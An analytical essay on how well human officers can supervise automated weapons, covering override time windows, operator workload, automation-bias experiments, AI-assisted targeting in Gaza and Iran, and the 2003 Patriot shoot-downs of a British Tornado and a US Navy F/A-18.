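An officer can, however, do much of the understanding before the override window opens. Someone who has followed a returning patrol on the display for ten minutes may recognise it immediately when the machine marks it as hostile. Human-factors researchers call this situational awareness. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), explains that it consists of perceiving what is around, grasping what it means and projecting what will happen next. The report adds that poorly introduced automation can make it harder for operators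 to keep this picture up to date. An operator who looks at the display only when an alarm sounds has to do all the understanding within the window.

### Windows for different weapons

Armed forces rarely publish the override windows for their weapons. The estimates below use round figures for speed and distance and subtract the same two delays as before, adjusted for each case. They show how much the windows differ but do not describe any particular system.

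| Threat and defence | Assumptions | Time to arrival | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, close-in gun | First track at 5 km, 2 s to classify, gun opens fire at 2 km | 17 s | 8 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s, close-in gun | As above | 6 s | 1 s |
| Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s, interceptor | First track at 25 km, 10 s to classify, last launch 15 s before arrival | 83 s | 58 s |
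| Sea-skimming missile at 900 m/s, interceptor | As above | 28 s | 3 s |
| Ballistic missile with a range of 300 km, local radar only | First track 60 s before impact, 10 s to classify, last launch 30 s before impact | 60 s | 20 s |
| The same ballistic missile, distant sensors | First track one minute after launch, other delays as above | 187 s | 147 s |
| Propeller drone at 50 m/s, interceptor | First track at 25 km, 10 s to classify, last launch 15 s before arrival | 500 s | 475 s |

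Close-in guns leave the least time to override because they are a last defence and reach only a couple of kilometres. A person can interrupt a burst but cannot recall rounds already fired. Phalanx can fire 75 rounds a second, so it can fire about 19 more during the quarter-second a person might take to react.

The curve of the Earth is the main limit on warning time against sea-skimming missiles. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is at most about 28 kilometres away. The crew can gain time if an aircraft or another ship detects the missile earlier and passes on its position.

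A ballistic missile is much faster but climbs high, where distant radars and satellites can follow it. One with a range of 300 kilometres flies for about four minutes. Its steep, regular path is also easier to recognise than a low-flying missile's, so the officer has less to work out. The time left depends heavily on whether early warning reaches the battery. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars US forces ran Patriot in a fully automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with operators monitoring it. They argue that faster threats have made automated help unavoidable, but they call the number of attacks on friendly forces in those wars unacceptable.

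Slow, long-range drones that radar picks up early can leave time for human approval, so speed is a weak reason to do without it. An officer with 475 seconds could make 47 checks of 10 seconds each. But a small quadcopter that rises above a treeline 500 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second arrives in only 25 seconds.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article defends this by citing mass attacks and the need to fire within fractions of a second. Mass attacks are the stronger reason. An officer has minutes to decide about one drone at 25 kilometres, but may have only a few seconds for each drone when a hundred arrive together.

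A crew has longer to override a weapon if it can abort the weapon in flight. In the first example, with the fast missile, suppose that the interceptor flies for 10 seconds and the crew can abort it until 2 seconds before impact. If the ship launches at the last useful moment, the officer has 8 seconds in addition to the original 3. With the response times assumed earlier, *p* rises from about 1 per cent to a little over half. Each abort uses up an interceptor, but that is a small loss compared with shooting down an airliner.

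The same reasoning applies to attack drones that search for targets on the ground. The time the operator has to override depends on when they first see which target the software has chosen. If the choice appears only as the drone begins a dive from 500 metres at 50 metres a second, the operator has less than 10 seconds, however long the drone has been circling. A drone that shows its choice and keeps circling until a timer runs out may give the operator minutes. Both drones need a working link throughout, and any delay on the link adds to *T*.

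### How many weapons one person can supervise

So far, one officer has been watching one weapon system. Armed forces also want one person to supervise many weapons, and robotics researchers have a simple measure of how far that can go. It is called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which credits the idea to Olsen and Goodrich, gives it as:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

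Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it before it can be left alone again. If each weapon can go 110 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, one operator can in theory look after 12 weapons.

Estimates from real tasks vary a good deal. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found little gain beyond about eight robots in a simulated search task, and that they expected the limit to depend on the task.

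*FleetScape* (2026), which describes a system for supervising fleets of inspection drones, timed pilots at work and found that they took about 51 seconds to replan a route, about 38 to take manual control and about 5 to send up a recharged drone. Each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average, which implies a fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) of roughly nine to twelve. But in a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of only 2.30 with a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 with one that could not. So a maker's claim that one soldier can supervise ten weapons means little unless the maker also describes what the soldier has to do for each one.

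Fan-out also assumes that requests arrive evenly spaced, but many can arrive close together even when the average load is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would take 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but adds that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) measured how long requests went unattended in an experiment with remote operators who helped automated vehicles past road works. The average time rose with the number of requests. It was shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

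A weapon under a veto fires when its window closes, whereas a stopped car only loses time while it waits. When several weapons choose targets at the same moment, the number one person can check is the window divided by the time per check, rounded down. With twelve weapons, a 30-second window and 10 seconds per check, the operator can check three, although the fan-out formula allows twelve.

### When decisions arrive faster than checks

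Even if decisions come one at a time, an officer can fall behind before the average workload reaches 100 per cent. The standard queueing model shows how this happens when decisions arrive at random, checks vary in length around an average of 10 seconds, and one officer takes them in order. In this example, each decision has a window of 30 seconds from its arrival.

| Share of the officer's time in use | Average wait before a check begins | Checks finished within 30 s |
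|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 s | 78% |
| 80% | 40 s | 45% |
| 90% | 90 s | 26% |

An officer who is busy 80 per cent of the time still misses more than half the windows for an override, because decisions sometimes come in clusters. The officer could miss fewer by skipping decisions whose windows have already closed, but the weapon would already have fired at those targets.

Above 100 per cent, the officer cannot check every decision, whatever order they are taken in. If a new decision arrives every 8 seconds and a check takes 10, the officer can check at most four out of five. Under case-by-case approval, the unchecked requests pile up and those engagements do not go ahead. The crew will notice this, perhaps when an attack gets through. Under a veto, the unchecked engagements go ahead on the standing authorisation alone, and the console may show no sign of a problem.

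The officer can try to catch up by shortening each check. At 5 seconds per check, the workload falls to about 63 per cent, but the officer looks at less evidence each time. The officer can also decide on targets in groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes how one command to many robots greatly reduces the interaction time for each. An officer might approve fire on all eight slow missiles as a single raid in 10 seconds, leaving 48 seconds. But if one of the eight tracks is a friendly aircraft, the officer has approved fire on that too. Group approval works like a very short standing authorisation, and its quality depends on how well the officer knows that the group contains only missiles.

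A large number of targets also causes trouble when a machine only proposes them. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, according to The Cipher Brief. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets, so a backlog means missed opportunities but does not in itself cause unchecked attacks.

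At 10 seconds each, 12,000 checks would take one person 33 hours, less than a working week. At two minutes each, they would take 400 hours, or a 40-hour week for ten people. An army short of analysts can therefore keep up with the list by shortening each check, and The Cipher Brief asks at what point exhausted analysts would be rubber-stamping it.

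## Why supervisors with enough time still do not intervene

Lack of time explains only some of the mistakes that supervisors let through. An officer who has 58 seconds for a 10-second check may still let the weapon fire at the wrong target. The chance that a supervisor stops a wrong engagement is the chance of having enough time multiplied by the chance of stopping the engagement when there is enough time. An officer who has enough time in nine cases out of ten, and catches half the mistakes in those cases, stops 45 per cent of wrong engagements.

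Supervisors with enough time may not be paying attention, may not understand what they see, or may trust the machine too much to check it. They may also suspect a mistake but feel pressure not to intervene. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a shorter watch helps an officer who is bored, but not one who believes the machine is always right.

### Attention on a quiet watch

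An air-defence crew may watch a display for weeks without seeing a real attack. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research that found even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Too little work can be even more troublesome than too much, although designers usually look first for signs of too much.

Good automation adds to the problem because it takes over the routine work that gave operators a reason to look. Some designers respond by making operators keep a log. Hawley and colleagues object that people can write entries without thinking about what they mean. An officer might log a patrol's departure at 01:40 and still fail to connect it with an unknown track at 02:20.

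A lapse in attention matters more when the override window is short. An officer who looks away for a minute still has plenty of time to stop an attack on the slow propeller drone in the earlier examples, but would miss the entire 58-second window for the slower of the two sea-skimming missiles.

### Losing the picture

Even alert supervisors may not know what is going on, because they see only what a computer passes on, whereas people who operate a system by hand learn its condition as they work. According to Hawley and colleagues, supervisors tend to lose their skills as well as their situational awareness.

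To step in effectively, a supervisor needs a mental model, meaning an idea of how the system turns inputs into outputs. The way engineers divide work between people and the machine can prevent the supervisor from forming one. Engineers often automate whatever they can afford to and leave people with the rest. The remaining tasks may be few and easy, but so unrelated that nobody could see the logic behind them. Hawley and colleagues doubt that a person who had no coherent job while the machine worked can take over when it fails.

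*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a modelling study of drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs), estimates how much this reduces the number of drones one operator can control. The model counts the time drones wait while the operator gets reoriented, deals with other drones or fails to realise that one needs help. Together, these delays reduced the number by up to 67 per cent. A highly automated system under management by exception should avoid most of the queuing for a busy operator, but lost situational awareness still reduced the number by 36 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce the twelve weapons in the earlier fan-out example to seven.

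Experiments disagree on whether people stay better informed when they must approve each engagement than when they can only veto it. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent (approval) and management by exception (veto) for people supervising up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, consent gave the best situational awareness and performance, but a later study by Ruff's group found no difference.

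Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment more closely resembled supervising a weapon with the power to veto its actions. Twelve students, officer trainees and active-duty military personnel each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the planning software. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Sometimes a chat message cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it.

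The operators with the veto scored highest on questions about the current situation, perhaps because they had less to do, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance. They were no better at predicting what would happen next. Across all versions, the drones wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Operators with the veto made more of these mistakes than those with the two intermediate versions, which Cummings and Mitchell take as a sign of automation bias. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, and weaker than the evidence for an effect of workload. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and operators with the least automated version, which showed the schedule as a table of text, also made more mistakes than the intermediate groups.

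The version closest to management by consent did worst in the busy sessions, the opposite of Ruff's first result. It highlighted periods when the operator would soon be overloaded and suggested postponing an attack. Operators then requested so many postponements that they increased their own workload. A small change to the display can apparently affect performance as much as who makes the final decision.

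### Automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, as when an air-defence officer overlooks a missile because no alarm sounded. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when an officer approves fire on an airliner because the display labels it a missile.

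Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes how it worked. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

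| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students followed about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Boredom cannot explain this, because an event came every 40 seconds on average and the joystick needed constant attention. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

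Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events where it worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. But the simulator counted every error equally. In air defence, a single commission error may destroy an airliner, so an aid with the same record could do more harm than good.

The students might have seen the gauges and ignored them, or never looked at them. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written story about an aircraft in trouble. The computer identified one engine as the problem, the gauges indicated the other, and the students knew how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not check. If so, showing the contrary evidence beside the machine's decision may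 help more than urging people to be careful, although a live console rarely shows how reliable each item on it is.

Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to commission or omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, nor did training that told students they must check. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. The second crew members also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. But these results give little support to the idea that two people at a console are automatically safer than one.

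### Pilots, cadets and the public

Professionals, like students in a laboratory, can act on a false automated warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test of pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine, although the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper checklists.

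There is much less evidence about weapons. In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a reasonable substitute for the fairly junior personnel who do this work.

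A newer experiment casts some doubt on that assumption. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to trust the algorithm too much or too little than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

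Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those invited, and took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. The survey is therefore encouraging evidence about future officers' judgement, but provides little evidence about a tired crew's attention in the fifth hour of a watch. Active-duty personnel took part only in Cummings and Mitchell's small experiment, and no participant in any of these studies believed they faced a real missile attack.

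More accurate weapons may also make supervisors worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a machine is right 999 times in a row, its supervisor learns to see checking as wasted effort and is least prepared when it makes a mistake on the thousandth.

### Pressure to let the machine proceed

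Heavy workload is one reason some supervisors notice a possible mistake and still do nothing. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, some overloaded operators ignored one or more of their four drones to concentrate on the rest. Others tried to watch all four and missed most of their deadlines. One operator left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. Ignoring some drones gave better results than trying to watch all four, but under a veto, a weapon that its supervisor has decided to ignore continues to fire.

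Habit and training can also keep supervisors from intervening. Horowitz and Kahn blame Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 partly on an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. A crew that always leaves a system in one mode will need an unusually good reason to switch modes during an attack.

Rank may add to the pressure, though none of these experiments tested it. A junior officer who vetoes an engagement contradicts the machine and perhaps also the captain who authorised it to fire. Skitka told Aviation Today that people tend to treat a computer itself as an authority. She also compared it to a teammate, because people make less effort and feel less responsible when they share a task.

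Fear of blame may also discourage supervisors from intervening. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If this holds for weapons, officers who must approve each engagement should be more cautious about firing. Officers who have only a veto should be more inclined to let the weapon fire, because an officer who intervenes becomes responsible for any missile that gets through.

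Armed forces often try to counter these pressures by stating that the human remains accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, suggests that this may not be enough. The researchers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they personally felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

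### Approving targets by the thousand

All these causes can operate together when a machine produces a long list of targets for people to approve. In two recent military examples, the machine recommends targets and a strike formally requires a human decision. These examples show what may happen to human approval when there are many targets to review, but not how a veto over automatic firing works.

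In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, reported that Israel used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

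An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 an hour but would have almost no time to examine the evidence. The Cipher Brief treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as an established fact. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required, under Israel's rules of engagement, before accepting a target.

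On their account, the important decision comes earlier, when a commander sets the confidence required to list someone. A lower threshold adds names to the list, including more wrong ones, before any analyst sees it. Analysts can still remove the mistakes if they check thoroughly. If they check only that the target is a man, the commander's threshold works much like the conditions of a standing authorisation, even though an officer approves every strike. The public evidence does not establish how thoroughly the analysts checked.

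The US war against Iran in 2026 raised similar concerns on a larger scale. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire, or about one every 86 seconds. Kahn and colleagues say Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources to help identify targets. The system delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

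The pace does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can work at the same time and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. Staff numbers would allow a better estimate. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps had earlier used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had worked through 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, they would have had 29 minutes of staff time for each, compared with 48 hours for 2,000 people. Half an hour could be enough to check a known radar site, but probably not to establish who is inside a house.

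More time will help only if analysts have something independent to check against. Skitka's students could have caught every wrong instruction by looking at a gauge. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents built on large language models could remove this kind of check. Such an agent can interpret a commander's request, decide which sensors to use and reconcile conflicting reports. If a drone detects four vehicles and a patrol reports a small convoy, the agent decides what the discrepancy means, and the human approves the agent's conclusion without having seen the choices behind it.

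Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use these agents to combine data or manage battles when lives are at stake. She admits it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. Her conclusion may be too broad, since an agent could display the conflicting reports along with its own interpretation. But an analyst who had to reconstruct every choice the agent made would lose much of the speed that made it attractive.

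### When the machine was right

Supervisors also make mistakes by intervening. One cause can be algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *USS Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one.

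Unnecessary vetoes can easily outnumber useful ones because most of a good system's decisions are correct. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 engagement decisions and 10 are wrong. An officer who stops 90 per cent of the wrong engagements and 5 per cent of the right ones will stop 9 wrong and about 50 right. Vetoing a correct strike on a fixed depot may just delay it, but people may die if the officer vetoes the interception of a missile aimed at a city. The Cipher Brief warns that requiring approval for each interception in a mass drone attack could cause more military and civilian casualties.

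A commander could order the officer to be more suspicious. The officer might then stop 95 per cent of the wrong engagements (between 9 and 10) but also 20 per cent of the right ones (198). Judged by the number of interventions, this officer would look more than three times as active, but almost all the extra vetoes would be mistakes. An officer who could see whether a track had come from a civilian airport might stop more of the wrong engagements and fewer of the right ones.

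## What air-defence accidents show

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Soldiers were at the consoles both times. Military inquiries into both fratricides (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces) established a good deal about what the soldiers could see and do, but published accounts still differ on who or what decided to fire.

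### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit side by side. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them. The tactical control assistant helps with identification and fires the missile, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre, where a tactical director coordinates them.

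*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public description of how crews use Patriot. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the system since the late 1970s and was the lead author of the 2005 report on air-defence automation cited earlier. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, which is case-by-case approval. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement, which is a veto. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

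Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Once it is running, operators have few chances to influence how the software chooses and engages targets, and can mostly only let it run or stop it. A system designed for supervision would make it easy for an officer to let the software deal with ballistic missiles but hold fire on one doubtful track until another unit has looked at it.

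The mode's history helps explain this. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed a person's permission to start and then fought largely by itself. This was reasonable for the opening minutes of a nuclear war, but Patriot works much lower, in air that it shares with friendly aircraft, and its software handled anything ambiguous badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

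The Army changed its mind about the automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because, Hawley writes, those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. The Army was delighted with Patriot after the war, and he thinks its confidence turned into complacency. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none had been shot down.

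Bertuccelli's rough timings suggest that a person could approve some of these engagements. He allows 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the missile's data. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, and he gives the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes. But that leaves enough time only if somebody detects the missile soon after launch and no others arrive with it.

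### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, and McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, set the events in the air and on the ground side by side. Combining the two gives this sequence:

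| Stage | In the Tornado | In the Patriot battery |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Ground crew test the equipment that answers the coded radio query, and it works | Crew watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles |
| Return to Kuwait | Aircrew complete their checks and note that the switches are set correctly | Radar detects the aircraft |
| Start of the descent | Pilot turns the nose down towards the base | Software classifies the track as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery; the query gets no reply |
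| About one minute | Descent continues | Crew decide to engage and launch |
| 02:48 | Missile hits the aircraft at 17,938 feet | |

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's own transmissions, so the crew believed that they were the target.

The board found that the crew launched the missile, that they had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had delayed firing. US investigators similarly determined that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. In both accounts, the crew authorised the shot. Some writers have instead treated the shoot-down as an automatic launch that nobody stopped. Bertuccelli, writing in the month when the ministry published its summary, noted that both Patriot shoot-downs were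 "believed" to have happened in automatic mode.

The Ministry of Defence summary does not name the firing mode, so some doubt remains. It lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, but "autonomous" here means that the battery was working without a direct connection to its headquarters. The battery may have been set to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, leaving the crew to decide whether to fire at an anti-radiation missile. That would explain why both versions have circulated, but it is a guess.

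If the crew did authorise the shot, case-by-case approval failed even though they had a minute to use it. The board's reasons show how little the minute was worth to them:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. A Tornado beginning its descent met them.
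- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the air traffic around them.
- The Tornado's responder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Allied aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment.
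- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not taught them to identify false alarms.

The crew launched once the track had met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. But the software had already applied those criteria, so the crew largely repeated its check and had little independent evidence that might have contradicted it.

The crew also acted within their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile. The board thought those rules did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. Together, the rules and the programmed criteria worked like a standing authorisation that covered too wide a class of targets. Somebody had made most of the decision before the war, for every theatre at once, and the crew gave the final approval. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister,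 told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They had batteries put their launchers on standby and left the software in automatic mode, though they could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic. The software could still choose a target, but no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready.

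This arrangement seems to provide an extra human decision. Whether it does depends on the mode:

| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Someone orders the launchers to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Battery cannot fire | Battery waits for the operator to authorise a shot |
| Automatic | Battery cannot fire | First available launcher fires at the target the software has chosen |

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot crew mistook one for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected it, and its crew concluded that a missile was heading for them or the troops they were defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) takes this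 sequence from a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. According to the summary, each report made the operators more confident in the others.

The agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both used the same kind of radar and software, and a shared fault could lead both to make the same mistake. The screens were also convincing. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, reported that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery, Echo. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion but had left Echo before the shoot-down, and his account of that night relies on unnamed sources.

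The tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the battery prepared. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so returning a launcher to ready released the shot. The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs reports that the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

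On this account, no person decided to engage that track. The software had made that decision, the standby setting had kept the system from firing, and an officer lifted standby expecting another human decision to follow. In the terms used here, standby was a system-level stop, and lifting it put a standing authorisation back into force. The human step that the commanders had added did not include a judgement about the target.

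In other accounts, people played a more deliberate role. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, in which the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire without independently examining the information available to him.

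Hawley's version is the most likely of the three. His team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, and Central Command's wording fits his account better than the newspaper's paraphrase does. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report, gives that wording. It says that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two missiles launched, and that soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. The evidence is too weak to rule out an operator's approval. Riggs found that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, which made an exact reconstruction nearly impossible.

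Accounts also differ on what the radar had tracked. Central Command described an aircraft that operators mistook for a missile. Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, with no missile there. In this account, the interceptor flew to the track's location, switched on its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile, and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the crew could not have recognised the aircraft from the symbol on their display, because the symbol did not represent an aircraft. They could still have noticed that something was wrong with the track.

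### The reprimand for not aborting

An Army board of inquiry later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement, though the board thought he had enough evidence to do so after the missiles launched. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as easier to foresee than it was. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

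The timing supports him. White radioed that he saw the two missiles launch, and less than ten seconds later they destroyed his aircraft, according to his father's account in the NBC News Clone copy. In that time, the director had to realise that an order to get ready had turned into an attack, decide that two batteries and his own command centre were all wrong to call the track a missile, and get an abort command to the weapon. Under the response times assumed earlier, an officer with ten full seconds completes one ordinary check in half of cases, and this check was much harder. If the director had been wrong to abort, a missile that he believed might carry chemical weapons would have landed on American soldiers.

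But the objection applies only to those last seconds. A director who does not know which mode his batteries are in cannot know what his orders will do, and he did not need hindsight to find out the mode. It is harder to judge how much of this was his fault, because the standby procedure was a few days old and made an ordinary phrase dangerous. McCarthy, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warns that investigators often stop when they find an operator to blame, although the system's design or the organisation may have shaped that operator's decision.

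It is unclear whether anyone issued the reprimand. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that there were no plans to punish those involved and that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

### Why Hawley expected it

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory about his crews: "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley told his director that the accidents did not surprise him. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army against its reliance on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. When he later gave the paper to the Army's investigators, one of their technical specialists told him that he had predicted everything.

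Hawley's team traced the Patriot shoot-downs to decisions made long before the war. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users), Hawley (2007) starts with what he calls undisciplined automation. Engineers left the crew whatever tasks they had not automated, and nobody properly established what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

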